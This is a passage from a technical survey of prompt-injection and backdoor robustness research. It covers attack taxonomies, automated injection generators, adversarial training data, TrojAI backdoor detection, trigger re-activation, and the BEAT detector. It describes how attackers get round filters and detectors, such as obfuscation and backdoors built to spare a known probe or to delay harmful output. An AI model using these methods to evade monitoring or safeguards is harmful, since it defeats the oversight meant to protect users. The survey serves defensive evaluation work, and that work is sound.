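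Damianakis and Psounis conclude that adaptive attackers favor the classes that benchmarks neglect. The competition supports this for obfuscation, which appears in 69% of its templates and 5% of the benchmarks' templates, but scenario framing was rarer in the competition than in the benchmarks. The contestants also had an obvious reason to obfuscate, because they faced filters. These percentages describe attempted attacks, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this contest and a similar one achieved their goal.

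A rare class may not be an important one. Damianakis and Psounis also classified thirteen publicly disclosed incidents. Instruction manipulation appeared in all of them, structural spoofing in five, and obfuscation in only one. Many of these attacks depended mainly on how they were delivered, which PIAtlas doesn't cover. A test could therefore include all 34 techniques and still miss an attack that depends on where the text is placed.

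### Why omitting a class overstates robustness

A benchmark that omits some classes gives an incomplete picture, and for worst-case robustness the error is always in the same direction. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, give the argument. Let $R_c$ be the survival rate for class $c$, the share of scenarios in which the target resists the best attacker who uses only that class. Let $C$ be the set of all classes and $S$ the set that a test includes. Then

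$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c \qquad \text{whenever } S \subseteq C$$

Every tested class belongs to the full set, so the lowest survival rate in the full set can't be higher than the lowest rate among the tested classes. The two rates are equal only if the test includes a class with the lowest rate in the full set.

Suppose our email assistant has these survival rates, and the company tests three of the six classes:

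| Class | Survival rate | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 95% | yes |
| Structural spoofing | 90% | yes |
| Obfuscation | 40% | no |
| Social engineering | 85% | yes |
| Scenario framing | 92% | no |
| Output coercion | 88% | no |

The company reports that the assistant withstands at least 85% of attacks in every class, but the true minimum is 40%. Adding scenario framing and output coercion to the test would not change the reported minimum, but adding obfuscation would lower it by 45 percentage points.

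Unlike a minimum, an average can look worse when attack classes are left out. Here the omission makes it look better, since the three tested classes average 90% and all six average about 82%. But a test of only obfuscation and social engineering would average 62.5%, which is below the average for all six, even though its minimum would equal the minimum for all six.

Even the 40% is too high an estimate of the assistant's survival rate against an attacker who can choose a different class for each scenario. If obfuscation breaks none of the 10% of scenarios that structural spoofing breaks, an attacker who can use both breaks 70%, and the assistant survives in the other 30%.

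The inequality concerns true survival rates against the best possible attacker. Estimates from a few dozen cases can be too high or too low, and a weak attacker makes every class look safer than it is. Damianakis and Psounis report that in one of Google's tests, a Gemini model survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one form of structural spoofing. The general attacker could have used that form too, so its search must have missed many attacks of that form that would have worked.

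### Attackers that succeed often in few ways

Technique coverage can describe an attacker as well as a test set. For an attacker, Damianakis and Psounis count the techniques that worked at least once:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of techniques with at least one successful attack}}{\text{number of techniques in the taxonomy}}$$

They built an automated attacker, AutoPI, to score well on this measure. In each scenario, it has an LLM write one injection for every sub-technique in PIAtlas, then reworks the failures using an LLM judge's diagnosis, stopping at the first success. Another mode skips this sweep and only refines AgentDojo's standard injection. They compared AutoPI with three other attackers on AgentDojo, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Two of the three were trained in advance. Climbing the Hill was trained by reinforcement learning, in which successes make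 similar behavior more likely, and PIMiner had built up a library of strategies. The success rates below are from runs with equal compute, but the technique counts come from runs in which the trained attackers had more attempts.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, refining one injection | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
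| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep with two thirds as many techniques. More than 99% of its successful injections claimed authority. A defender that learned to ignore such claims might stop most of these injections, and the 84.1% does not reflect this. AutoDojo, the third attacker in the comparison, also reached 21 techniques, but it skips AgentDojo's hardest group of tasks.

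The full sweep's lead is smaller than the table suggests, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to register a technique. With 98 successes from each attacker, the sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. There is also a risk of circularity, since AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that scores them. To reduce this risk, Damianakis and Psounis gave the labeling model only the text of each successful attack, without identifying the attacker. They also compared embeddings of the attacks, a check that doesn't use the taxonomy. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's successes were as varied as AutoPI's by one embedding model and more varied by another. I would not put much weight on that result, because embeddings track technique poorly.

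When coverage is measured by successes, it depends on the target as well as the attacker. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, the full sweep broke only 6 of 97 scenarios. Those successes covered nine techniques, though the sweep had tried far more. A reader therefore needs the list of attempted techniques to judge how thorough a test was, because the list of successful ones describes the weaknesses it found.

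### When more successful attacks train a weaker defender

Developers also use automated attackers to produce training data, and Damianakis and Psounis argue that varied attacks make better data. They didn't train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so their results don't show whether this is true. He et al. did run such an experiment, using RL-Hammer and a similar attack generator called PISmith. Both generators are trained by reinforcement learning and receive a reward whenever an injection makes an agent carry out the attacker's task.

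The researchers ran both generators on 560 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks from AgentDyn, kept every injection that worked, and trained defenders on each collection. They tested the defenders on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were absent from training. One, ChatInject, is a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two are search programs that revise an injection up to about 250 times per pair.

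Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith found a working injection for 68.75% of the training pairs and produced 7,132 in all. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. PISmith's larger collection nevertheless trained the weaker defender. The strongest of the three test attacks succeeded on 47.5% of the test pairs after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

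He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which the defender learns to copy recorded correct behavior. The table gives the success rate of the strongest test attack. The last column gives results for a third generator, which they designed themselves.

| Defender | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
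|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four setups. With 40 test pairs, each pair accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The difference in the first row is sizable, at 19 broken pairs against 11, but in the other three rows the two generators differ by only one or two pairs, which could easily be chance. The weaker Qwen defender in the first row may also have been less cautious in general, since it completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks and the other completed 53. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a more successful attacker always supplies better training data, but it is much weaker evidence that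 a more successful attacker supplies worse data.

He and colleagues call the rates in this table "worst-case", but they take the highest of three averages. The earlier formula, which counts a pair as broken if any of the three attacks breaks it, would give the same rates or higher ones.

They attribute the result to mode collapse. Once a generator has found one technique that works, it can keep earning reward by reusing it across tasks, so training does little to push it toward others. PISmith includes a bonus for varied word choice, but the bonus shrinks once attacks start to succeed, which is when the generator has a technique to repeat. A collection of attacks can therefore grow by thousands of texts without adding a new technique.

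### Rewarding new techniques

To test for collapse, He and colleagues needed a way to measure techniques that didn't depend on wording. They adapted one from Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a study of jailbreaks. It works as follows:

1. An LLM reads each successful injection and writes a short explanation of every technique in it, leaving out the details of the task.
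2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector.
3. Dictionary learning finds a small set of vectors, called primitives, such that a weighted sum of just a few of them comes close to each explanation.
4. An LLM gives each primitive a name and a description, based on the explanations that contribute most to it.
5. For a new injection, the method selects the primitives that best reconstruct its explanation. An LLM grader then rates how fully they account for the attack.

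The rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score. A reworded old attack should score near 1 and an entirely new technique near 0. The third step solves

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}$$

where the columns of $X$ are the explanation vectors, the columns of $D$ are the primitives (with a length of at most 1), and $\Gamma$ contains the weights. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of all the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Embeddings are back in use here, but they now compare descriptions of techniques, from which most of the misleading detail is gone.

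For successive points in training, He and colleagues built a dictionary from each generator's successes up to that point and scored ChatInject, an unseen attack, against it. If a generator kept finding techniques that matter for ChatInject, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, while PISmith's stagnated or drifted downward after the first two of nine points. PISmith's later successes added almost nothing that helped explain the new attack.

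They then designed a generator that receives an extra reward for new techniques:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi \cdot (1 - \text{ES})$$

Here $\Phi$ is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and ES, the explainability score, measures how well the known techniques in the current dictionary explain the injection. A working injection with an ES of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, and one with an ES of 0.2 gets 0.8. A failed injection gets nothing, so the generator isn't rewarded for strange but useless text. Every 25 steps the researchers rebuild the dictionary with the newly found techniques, so repeating a recent discovery also brings little reward.

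Dictionaries from this generator scored about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama for the unseen attack. Training on its attacks also produced the most robust defender in all four setups (last column of the table). But this generator also had the highest success rate and the largest collection on both models, and it was trained on twelve task pairs per step, while the other two used four. Any of these differences could have contributed to its results.

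The Llama results are better evidence for the value of coverage because the three collections there were closer in size, at 1,671, 1,783 and 2,112 injections. With reinforcement learning, the strongest attack broke 4 of the 40 pairs after training on the new generator's attacks, compared with 10 and 11 after training on the other two collections. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the LLM grader against human judgments or shown that low coverage is the only cause of the differences.

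In the complete defense, PIPETTE, the agent also learns to reason before each action about whether it serves the user's task. The search programs, which were run on three models, had an ASR between 0% and 10%. These attackers were iterative-adaptive but had no instructions about how PIPETTE works.

### A defender that became more vulnerable to one attack

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, reports a more worrying case. The researchers started with a fixed set of training attacks and added injections that RL-Hammer had generated against Qwen3-4B. The generated attacks clustered on two templates. After training on the mixture, the attack success rate on an unseen attack family from InjecAgent rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

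The 25.7% appears to be the rate for the model with no defense, since the PIPETTE paper gives the same figure for that model. If so, the comparison can't separate the effects of the generated and fixed attacks, but it does show that training against injections can leave a model more vulnerable to one kind of injection than before. The average over five attack families, however, fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The paper treats all five as unseen, but they include the two templates on which the generated attacks clustered, so part of the improvement probably comes from attacks that were hardly new to the defender.

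Changing what the defender checks can improve generalization, as can widening the training data. In the same experiment, He and colleagues added reasoning about whether each action follows from the user's request. The average success rate over the five families fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, and that of a search program fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. This kind of check may carry over to unfamiliar attacks because an attacker can rewrite an injection without limit but can't change the user's request.

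They also tested a coverage reward like PIPETTE's by training a fresh defender on each 50-step stretch of a generator's output. With the reward, ASR on ChatInject fell from 50% for the defender trained on the first stretch to 20% for the one trained on the last. Without it, ASR rose from 20% to 25%. The trends favor the reward, but the final ASRs were only five points apart.

The paper also compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones. For each defense, He and colleagues took the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defenses was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. The comparison changes both the type of attack and the test cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 that the researchers had selected because a simple attack already worked on them.

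Comparing results within the 40 cases avoids this problem. On those cases, six adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 32.1% of the time against the undefended Qwen model and 33.8% of the time against the same model with the PIGuard detector. PIGuard had held the fixed attacks to an average success rate of 3.3%, but it seems to have provided no protection against attackers who could revise their injections.

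### How new are new jailbreaks?

Dabas and colleagues argue that most new jailbreaks recombine a limited set of skills, so a defender that has learned those skills and how they combine will face few unfamiliar attacks. If they are right, generalization is easier than it would be if a defender needed examples of every technique, since attackers can always invent more.

To test this, they collected jailbreaks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024 and extracted 16,901 skill descriptions. They split the attacks by date instead of at random. Attacks from before August 15, 2024 went into the dictionary, which compressed the skills into about 397 primitives, and later attacks served as the test. On average, five to seven primitives were enough to reconstruct a skill from a later attack. As they added more of the earlier attacks to the dictionary, its explainability score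 rose and then leveled off at about 4.3 to 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, or roughly 0.83 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Dabas and colleagues then trained models on jailbreaks that each combined several primitives. On Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, this made responses to unseen attacks less harmful without a surge in refusals of harmless requests. The trained open model was more robust than OpenAI's o4-mini on most attack families. They credit both the number of skills in the training data and the depth of the combinations. According to Damianakis and Psounis, covering more skills helps even when the amount of training data stays fixed, a control that the PIPETTE comparison lacks.

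In this study, "unseen" mostly means new combinations of older primitives. The test attacks are new, and the descriptions extracted from them count as unseen skills, but the study found that older primitives account for most of what those descriptions contain. The training results show that a model can learn to resist new combinations of familiar primitives, but they are much weaker evidence about attacks that use an unfamiliar one.

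A reconstruction may also prove less than it seems to. There are about five trillion ways to choose six primitives out of 397, so a dictionary might loosely explain almost any attack. The PIPETTE results are somewhat reassuring, since similar scores there went as low as 0.20. But those dictionaries had only 32 primitives, and the attacks and grader were different.

The test period was also short, at most about three and a half months, compared with about 21 months for the dictionary period. People who publish jailbreaks read one another's papers, so they probably borrow a good deal over a few months. Defenses that stopped the familiar skills would give attackers a stronger reason to look for others, and a collection of past papers can't show what they would find.

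How new an attack seems also depends on how finely attacks are divided. Nearly every attack is new in its wording, but all 1,488 older categories fit into PIAtlas's six classes without needing a seventh. What matters for a defender is whether its own training covered the technique. ChatInject imitates chat formatting, a long-established kind of structural spoofing. Yet the dictionary built from RL-Hammer's thousands of successes against Qwen explained it at only 0.20, so ChatInject would have been almost entirely new to a defender trained on those attacks.

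## Backdoor defenses on new triggers, models and domains

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger in private and builds it into the model before the defender receives the model. The defender doesn't know the trigger and often doesn't know whether there is one.

Papers on backdoor defenses claim that a defense detects backdoored models, detects inputs that contain a trigger, or removes the backdoor from the model.

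Suppose a defender trains 500 film-review classifiers with the "florbin" backdoor and 500 without it, builds a detector from them, and finds that it judges 99 of 100 new classifiers correctly. A model from a stranger could differ from these classifiers in at least five ways:

- The trigger could be a phrase, a sentence structure or, for a vision model, an object. An example from IARPA's *TrojAI*, the web page of a US research program on backdoors, is a system that classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian.
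- The planting method could be training from scratch on poisoned data, fine-tuning a finished model, corrupting the human feedback used in training, or editing the weights directly.
- The target behavior could be one fixed wrong answer, or it could be obedience to any harmful request that comes with the trigger, so that the output is different every time.
- The model family determines how large the network is and how its weights are arranged.
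- The domain could be images, text, network traffic or something else.

Researchers can hold out any of the five, much as LODO holds out a dataset.

### Hidden test models in the TrojAI program

IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It started the TrojAI program in 2020 to detect backdoors, which the program calls trojans, in finished models whose training data the buyer can't inspect. IARPA planned tests in many domains, partly "to explore solution generalization". Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report, count 19,264 models that the test team trained for this purpose, about half of them with backdoors. The program ran in rounds, each with its own type of model:

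1. The test team trained a collection of models and published some of them for the participants to learn from.
2. Each participating team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and uploaded it.
3. NIST ran the program on hidden test models, on machines with no network connection during the run.
4. The team received its scores and logs, and could submit again after a waiting period.

The organizers withheld the test models from participants because the program was meant to produce automatic detectors, and researchers with access could have studied each model by hand. NIST also ran the submitted detectors on the public training models. A detector that does much better on those than on the hidden test models has overfitted, and the difference between the two scores shows by how much.

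A detector can still become tuned to the hidden models if a team submits many times, because each score gives the team a little information about them. A third set of models, the holdout set, can expose this tuning. Most rounds had a holdout set, but the rounds on large language models did not.

| Round | Public training models | Hidden test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
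| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |
| Backdoor removal in language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | none |

The three language model rounds had 194 models, or 1% of the total, so nearly all of the program's evidence comes from other networks, most of them much smaller. The rounds were also small. If 6 of the 12 test models in the April 2024 round had backdoors, the AUC would rest on 36 comparisons between a backdoored model and a clean one, and a single wrong comparison would lower it by almost 0.03.

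Hiding the test models prevents cheating, but the same team made the training and test models for each round, so a round resembles the same-source tests described earlier. A good score is evidence that the detector works on new models from this team, but a model from someone else could differ in any of the five ways above.

False alarms were a major problem throughout the program. A badly trained classifier that keeps confusing two categories can look as if it has a backdoor. The test team therefore tried to train accurate models that were hard to fool, but participants still had to add filters for false alarms. Models on public websites have not been prepared this way, so false alarms may well be more common there.

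Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, even though nobody tampered with the model or its data.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

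The participants mostly used two approaches. The first is weight analysis, which checks a model's parameters for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. In a simple version, the defender computes statistics for each layer, such as the average size of its weights, in reference models known to be clean or backdoored. The defender trains a classifier on these statistics to detect backdoors, then applies it to the same statistics from the suspect model.

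This is fast, but according to Reese and colleagues it works best on small models when reference models are available. In large, complex networks, the trace of a backdoor becomes too faint to detect statistically.

How a backdoor is planted also matters. In the early image rounds, the test team trained each model from a different random starting point, so even two clean models had very different weights. In later rounds, the team added backdoors to pretrained models, which changed their weights only a little. Reese and colleagues note that this made detection easier in some ways, especially for weight analysis. Good results on fine-tuned models therefore may not carry over to models trained from scratch, even if the trigger is the same.

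Trigger inversion works backward from the suspect model to the trigger. The defender picks a possible target answer $t$ and searches for one change that produces this answer on many harmless inputs at once:

$$\hat{\delta}_t = \arg\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, t)$$

The symbols mean the same as in the worst-case formula in the first section, except that a single $\delta$ now has to work on all inputs, as a trigger does, instead of the attacker choosing a separate one for each input. The defender repeats the search with other target answers and suspects a backdoor if one of the patterns works far better than expected.

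Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's rounds, especially as the models grew. It takes much more computing time than weight analysis, and it depends on both the domain and the target behavior. With images, the search can follow gradients back to the pixels, but text consists of separate tokens, so there is no equally smooth path. The formula also assumes that the trigger leads to the same answer $t$ on every input. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, point out that this assumption fails when the trigger switches off a chatbot's refusals, because the chatbot then answers whatever harmful request it receives and there is no single $t$ to search for.

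These difficulties fit the program's conclusion that transfer between domains is limited. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work on images often fail on text. The teams could keep roughly the same overall approach, but each new domain required significant work. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

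### Detectors moved from one language model to another

A defender can also look for backdoors in a system's behavior. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) tested this on agents running on six language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Sanna collected 1,198 traces (step-by-step records of an agent at work). Half showed backdoor behavior, such as collecting confidential files when certain words appeared in a request. Sanna converted each trace into 51 numbers describing features such as step duration, tool use and output size.

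For each of six language models, Sanna trained a detector on 160 traces from that model and tested it on 40 new traces from every model. Detectors averaged 92.7% accuracy on the model they were trained on and 49.2% on the others, where guessing would give 50%. The best transfer, from GPT-OSS to GPT-5.1, reached only 54.0%. A majority vote among the six detectors reached only 62.8%, because five of the six had been trained on a different model from the one that produced the trace.

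Sanna then trained a single detector on traces from all six models and gave it the identity of the model that produced each trace. Accuracy rose to 90.6%. A detector trained on the same traces without this information reached 89.8%, a difference of about two test traces out of 240, so nearly all of the improvement came from having training examples from every model. Neither detector was tested on a model missing from its training data. That would require training on five models and testing on the sixth, and the study reports no such experiment.

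Sanna attributes the gap mainly to timing. Half of the ten timing features varied greatly between models, with a standard deviation of at least 80% of the mean. This explanation is plausible, but Sanna doesn't report a run without the timing features to confirm it. Timing also depends on the provider's servers, as Sanna acknowledges, so some of the gap may reflect differences between data centers.

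Sanna also simulated the backdoors by putting malicious examples into the agents' instructions or giving the agents compromised tools, rather than training backdoors into the models. The study therefore shows how badly a behavioral detector can transfer, but a backdoor in the weights might leave different traces.

Even 90.6% would leave an operator with many false alarms to check. Sanna considers a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, 100 of them backdoored. The detector would catch about 93 of the backdoored sessions but also flag about 703 harmless ones, so only 12% of its alarms would be real.

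### A detector whose thresholds did transfer

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports better results for a different kind of behavioral test. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that users download and combine with a public base model. Lelle trained adapters to classify prompts as injections or harmless, and planted a backdoor in some of them. When the trigger preceded an injection, the backdoored adapters classified it as harmless. With 25 poisoned training examples, the trigger worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 96%.

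To test an adapter, Lelle put each of 21 phrases in front of injections and counted how often the adapter changed its verdict to harmless. The detector flags an adapter if one phrase works much better than the rest or if the average over all phrases is too high. Lelle set the thresholds on 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They worked without adjustment on adapters for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B and for Llama 3.2 1B, a model from a different family. The Llama test covered only four adapters.

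Lelle also tried weight analysis on the same adapters. The best statistic measured how unevenly the weight changes were spread across an adapter's 196 modules. It separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly on the small Qwen model, with an AUC of 1.000, but the AUC fell to 0.65 on the larger Qwen and 0.56 on Llama. On the larger Qwen, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did.

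Some other weight statistics did separate the Llama adapters perfectly, but that comparison included only six adapters. A statistic unrelated to backdoors has at least a one-in-ten chance of separating six adapters perfectly in one direction or the other. Lelle had 19 candidate statistics, so a few perfect scores are weak evidence.

The right threshold for the weight statistic also depended on adapter size. A threshold set on medium-sized adapters missed every backdoor in smaller ones and flagged every clean larger one. A defender can at least read the size from the adapter's files and set a separate threshold for each size.

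One likely reason Lelle's behavioral thresholds transferred when Sanna's detectors did not is that Lelle measured something with the same meaning on every model. A clean adapter should hardly ever change its verdict because of an irrelevant phrase, so the normal rate of such changes is close to zero on any model. The normal duration of a step or size of an output, however, differs from one model to the next.

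Lelle's detector was much more sensitive to the choice of trigger. The main trigger was a citation of a particular internet standard, and the 21 phrases included that citation and five similar ones. The detector still separated the adapters perfectly without the original trigger, but its AUC fell to about 0.92 without any of the six. At a threshold that flagged no clean adapter, it missed four or five of the 30 backdoored ones, depending on the statistic. The missed adapters all had weak backdoors, planted with 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

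With a second trigger, made of ordinary words, the backdoor did not respond to any of the other types of phrase, and one of the detector's two statistics failed completely. A defender can therefore reuse the thresholds on a new model but still has to guess roughly what the trigger looks like.

The zero false positive rate also needs caution, because Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than those four and raising a false alarm.

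### When the original trigger stops working

A defender who detects a backdoor may find the model too useful to discard. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model's ordinary performance is still an unsolved problem. The methods tried in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be certain that the model is clean. Applying these methods to a model that never had a backdoor also makes it slightly worse.

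Researchers usually test whether a backdoor has been removed by trying the original trigger on the repaired model. After the repair, our film-review classifier may no longer react to "florbin" but still react to "florbins", or to some other string that activates the same internal mechanism. A low ASR for the original trigger shows only that this trigger has stopped working, and an attacker can still try others.

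Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, examined this possibility in image classifiers. They planted seven kinds of backdoor, applied six methods for removing them, and then searched for small changes to the triggers that would make them work again. In one version of the search, the attacker had full access to the repaired model, and in another could only send it images and see the scores. Before the repair, the original triggers worked 98.26% of the time on average. The table gives average success rates on CIFAR-10 after the repair. The last row is for clean models, which never had a backdoor.

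| Removal method | Original trigger | Altered trigger, full access | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| i-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| None (clean model) | not given | 85.00% | 56.98% |

SAU and FST look almost perfect in the first column, but altered triggers worked more than 90% of the time against both when the attacker had full access. That result is much less striking given the last row, where the search used to find those triggers also succeeded 85% of the time on clean models, because image classifiers are easy to fool with small, well-chosen changes. When the attacker could only query the models, those repaired with NAD, SAU and FST were harder to attack than the clean ones.

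So on CIFAR-10, the success of altered triggers is weak evidence that the old backdoor survived. The evidence is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, where the search with full access succeeded 71.04% of the time on repaired models and 39.76% on clean ones.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the repaired models. They identified the neurons that react most to the trigger and measured how similar the activity of these neurons is in two models. The result is the backdoor existence coefficient:

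$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{1 - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

Here $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity in layer $l$ between the repaired model and the backdoored original, $S^{(l)}_{C,A}$ is the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored original, and $N$ is the number of layers. If the similarity in some layer is 0.40 for the clean model and 0.85 for the repaired model, that layer contributes 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the repaired model resembles the backdoored original no more than a clean model does, and 1 means nothing has changed.

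The coefficient stayed well above zero for repaired models in which the original trigger hardly ever worked. In most cases, it also correlated strongly with the success of altered triggers. This supports the view that parts of the backdoor remained. But computing the coefficient requires the trigger and a clean version of the model, so researchers can use it but a buyer with a suspect model can't.

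### Exact and shifted triggers

Later work has tested backdoors with triggers that differ from the planted one even when nobody has tried to remove them. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, planted a single trigger in image classifiers and then tried a family of related triggers that never appeared in training. They call the loss in success the trigger generalization gap:

$$\text{gap} = \max\big(0,\; \text{ASR}_{\text{exact}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{shifted}}\big)$$

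In the default setting, the exact trigger worked 99.5% of the time and the shifted triggers 97.1%, a gap of 2.4 points. The gap stayed below ten points in all 75 combinations of dataset, network and share of poisoned data. A shifted trigger's success depended on whether it produced similar activity inside the network. Random variants from the same restricted set worked 75.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% for variants from outside it, which is about chance level with ten categories.

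Feng and colleagues designed their backdoor to respond to a whole family of triggers, and most older backdoors weakened more when the trigger changed. Their main experiments don't test the shifted triggers on clean models, a check that was very informative in the work of Zhu and colleagues. But a backdoor can respond to more than its planted trigger even when the attacker didn't design it to. Lelle trained adapters with one citation of an internet standard as the trigger. Once the backdoor was strong, similar citations of other standards from the same series activated it 96% of the time, while citations with the same structure but from other organizations did so only 17% of the time. On Llama, the backdoor instead responded to almost any phrase beginning with the common word at the start of the trigger. A defender can't predict this breadth from the trigger alone.

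The shifted triggers of Feng and colleagues generally succeeded more often against defenses that tried to clean the input than against defenses that reshaped the network's internal representations. This makes sense if the members of a trigger family look different but have a similar effect inside the network. However, the defenses that reshaped representations often reduced accuracy on ordinary images more.

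Papers on removing backdoors still rely on exact triggers in their tests. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) train a backdoored language model on extra harmless data and then make it unlearn that data, which they find also removes the old backdoor. On models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, the attack success rate fell from between 93% and 99% to below 1%. The method needed no information about the triggers, which were of four types (typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns). Text-prediction scores, used to check utility, got only slightly worse.

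This is good evidence of generalization across trigger types and model families. However, Rachapudi and colleagues planted all the backdoors by supervised fine-tuning and measured success only with the planted triggers, so their 1% has the same limitation as the first column of the table above. A stronger test would try related triggers on both the repaired models and clean ones, because the clean models would show how much success to expect without a backdoor.

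### BEAT and the attacker who knows the probe

A defender who doesn't trust removal can leave the backdoor in place and block inputs that contain the trigger. Yi and colleagues designed a detector called BEAT for this purpose. It targets backdoors that switch off a chatbot's refusals, and it needs only the ability to send the model text and read the replies. It works as follows:

1. The defender chooses a harmful request that the model consistently refuses. This is the probe.
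2. The defender samples ten replies to the probe, keeping only the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) of each.
3. When a user's message arrives, BEAT attaches it to the probe and samples ten more replies.
4. An embedding model turns all the replies into vectors, and BEAT computes how far apart the two sets are.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, BEAT flags the message.

A harmless message leaves the model's refusals of the probe mostly unchanged, but a message with the trigger makes the model start complying, so its replies look quite different. BEAT can therefore be used without knowing what the trigger looks like or what the attacker wants the model to write.

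Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on triggers that were single words, phrases and long passages. They planted backdoors by fine-tuning three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, and also used five public models that other researchers had backdoored through human-feedback training. BEAT's average AUC was 0.996, and it caught every triggered message at a false positive rate of 5%. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the AUC was 0.937, or 0.965 with three probes. BEAT also detected three kinds of jailbreak prompt, with AUCs from 0.910 to 0.988. The tests vary the trigger, the planting method and the model, but the target behavior is always the loss of refusals. Yi and colleagues left out backdoors that make a model give a particular wrong answer.

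They also tried six attackers who knew how BEAT works, all on one Llama model with a one-word trigger:

| What the attacker did | AUC |
|---|---|
| Planted the backdoor so that it spares the probe | 0.426 |
| Limited the backdoor to one class of harmful requests | 0.997 |
| Trained the model to change its output as little as possible | 0.997 to 0.800 |
| Spread the harmful answer over two turns | 0.999 |
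| Delayed the harmful part of the answer | 0.474 |
| Added instructions about how the reply should begin | 0.886 |

Hiding made the third attacker's backdoor less effective. At the setting that lowered the AUC to 0.800, the backdoor worked only 15% of the time.

Against the first attacker, BEAT did slightly worse than guessing. Yi and colleagues call this attacker unrealistic, arguing that the defender can choose from endless possible probes, keep the choice secret and change it at random. This argument is reasonable. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to rely on a secret that is easy to replace and hard to extract, and a probe is certainly easy to replace. The attacker also has to plant the backdoor before the defender picks the probe.

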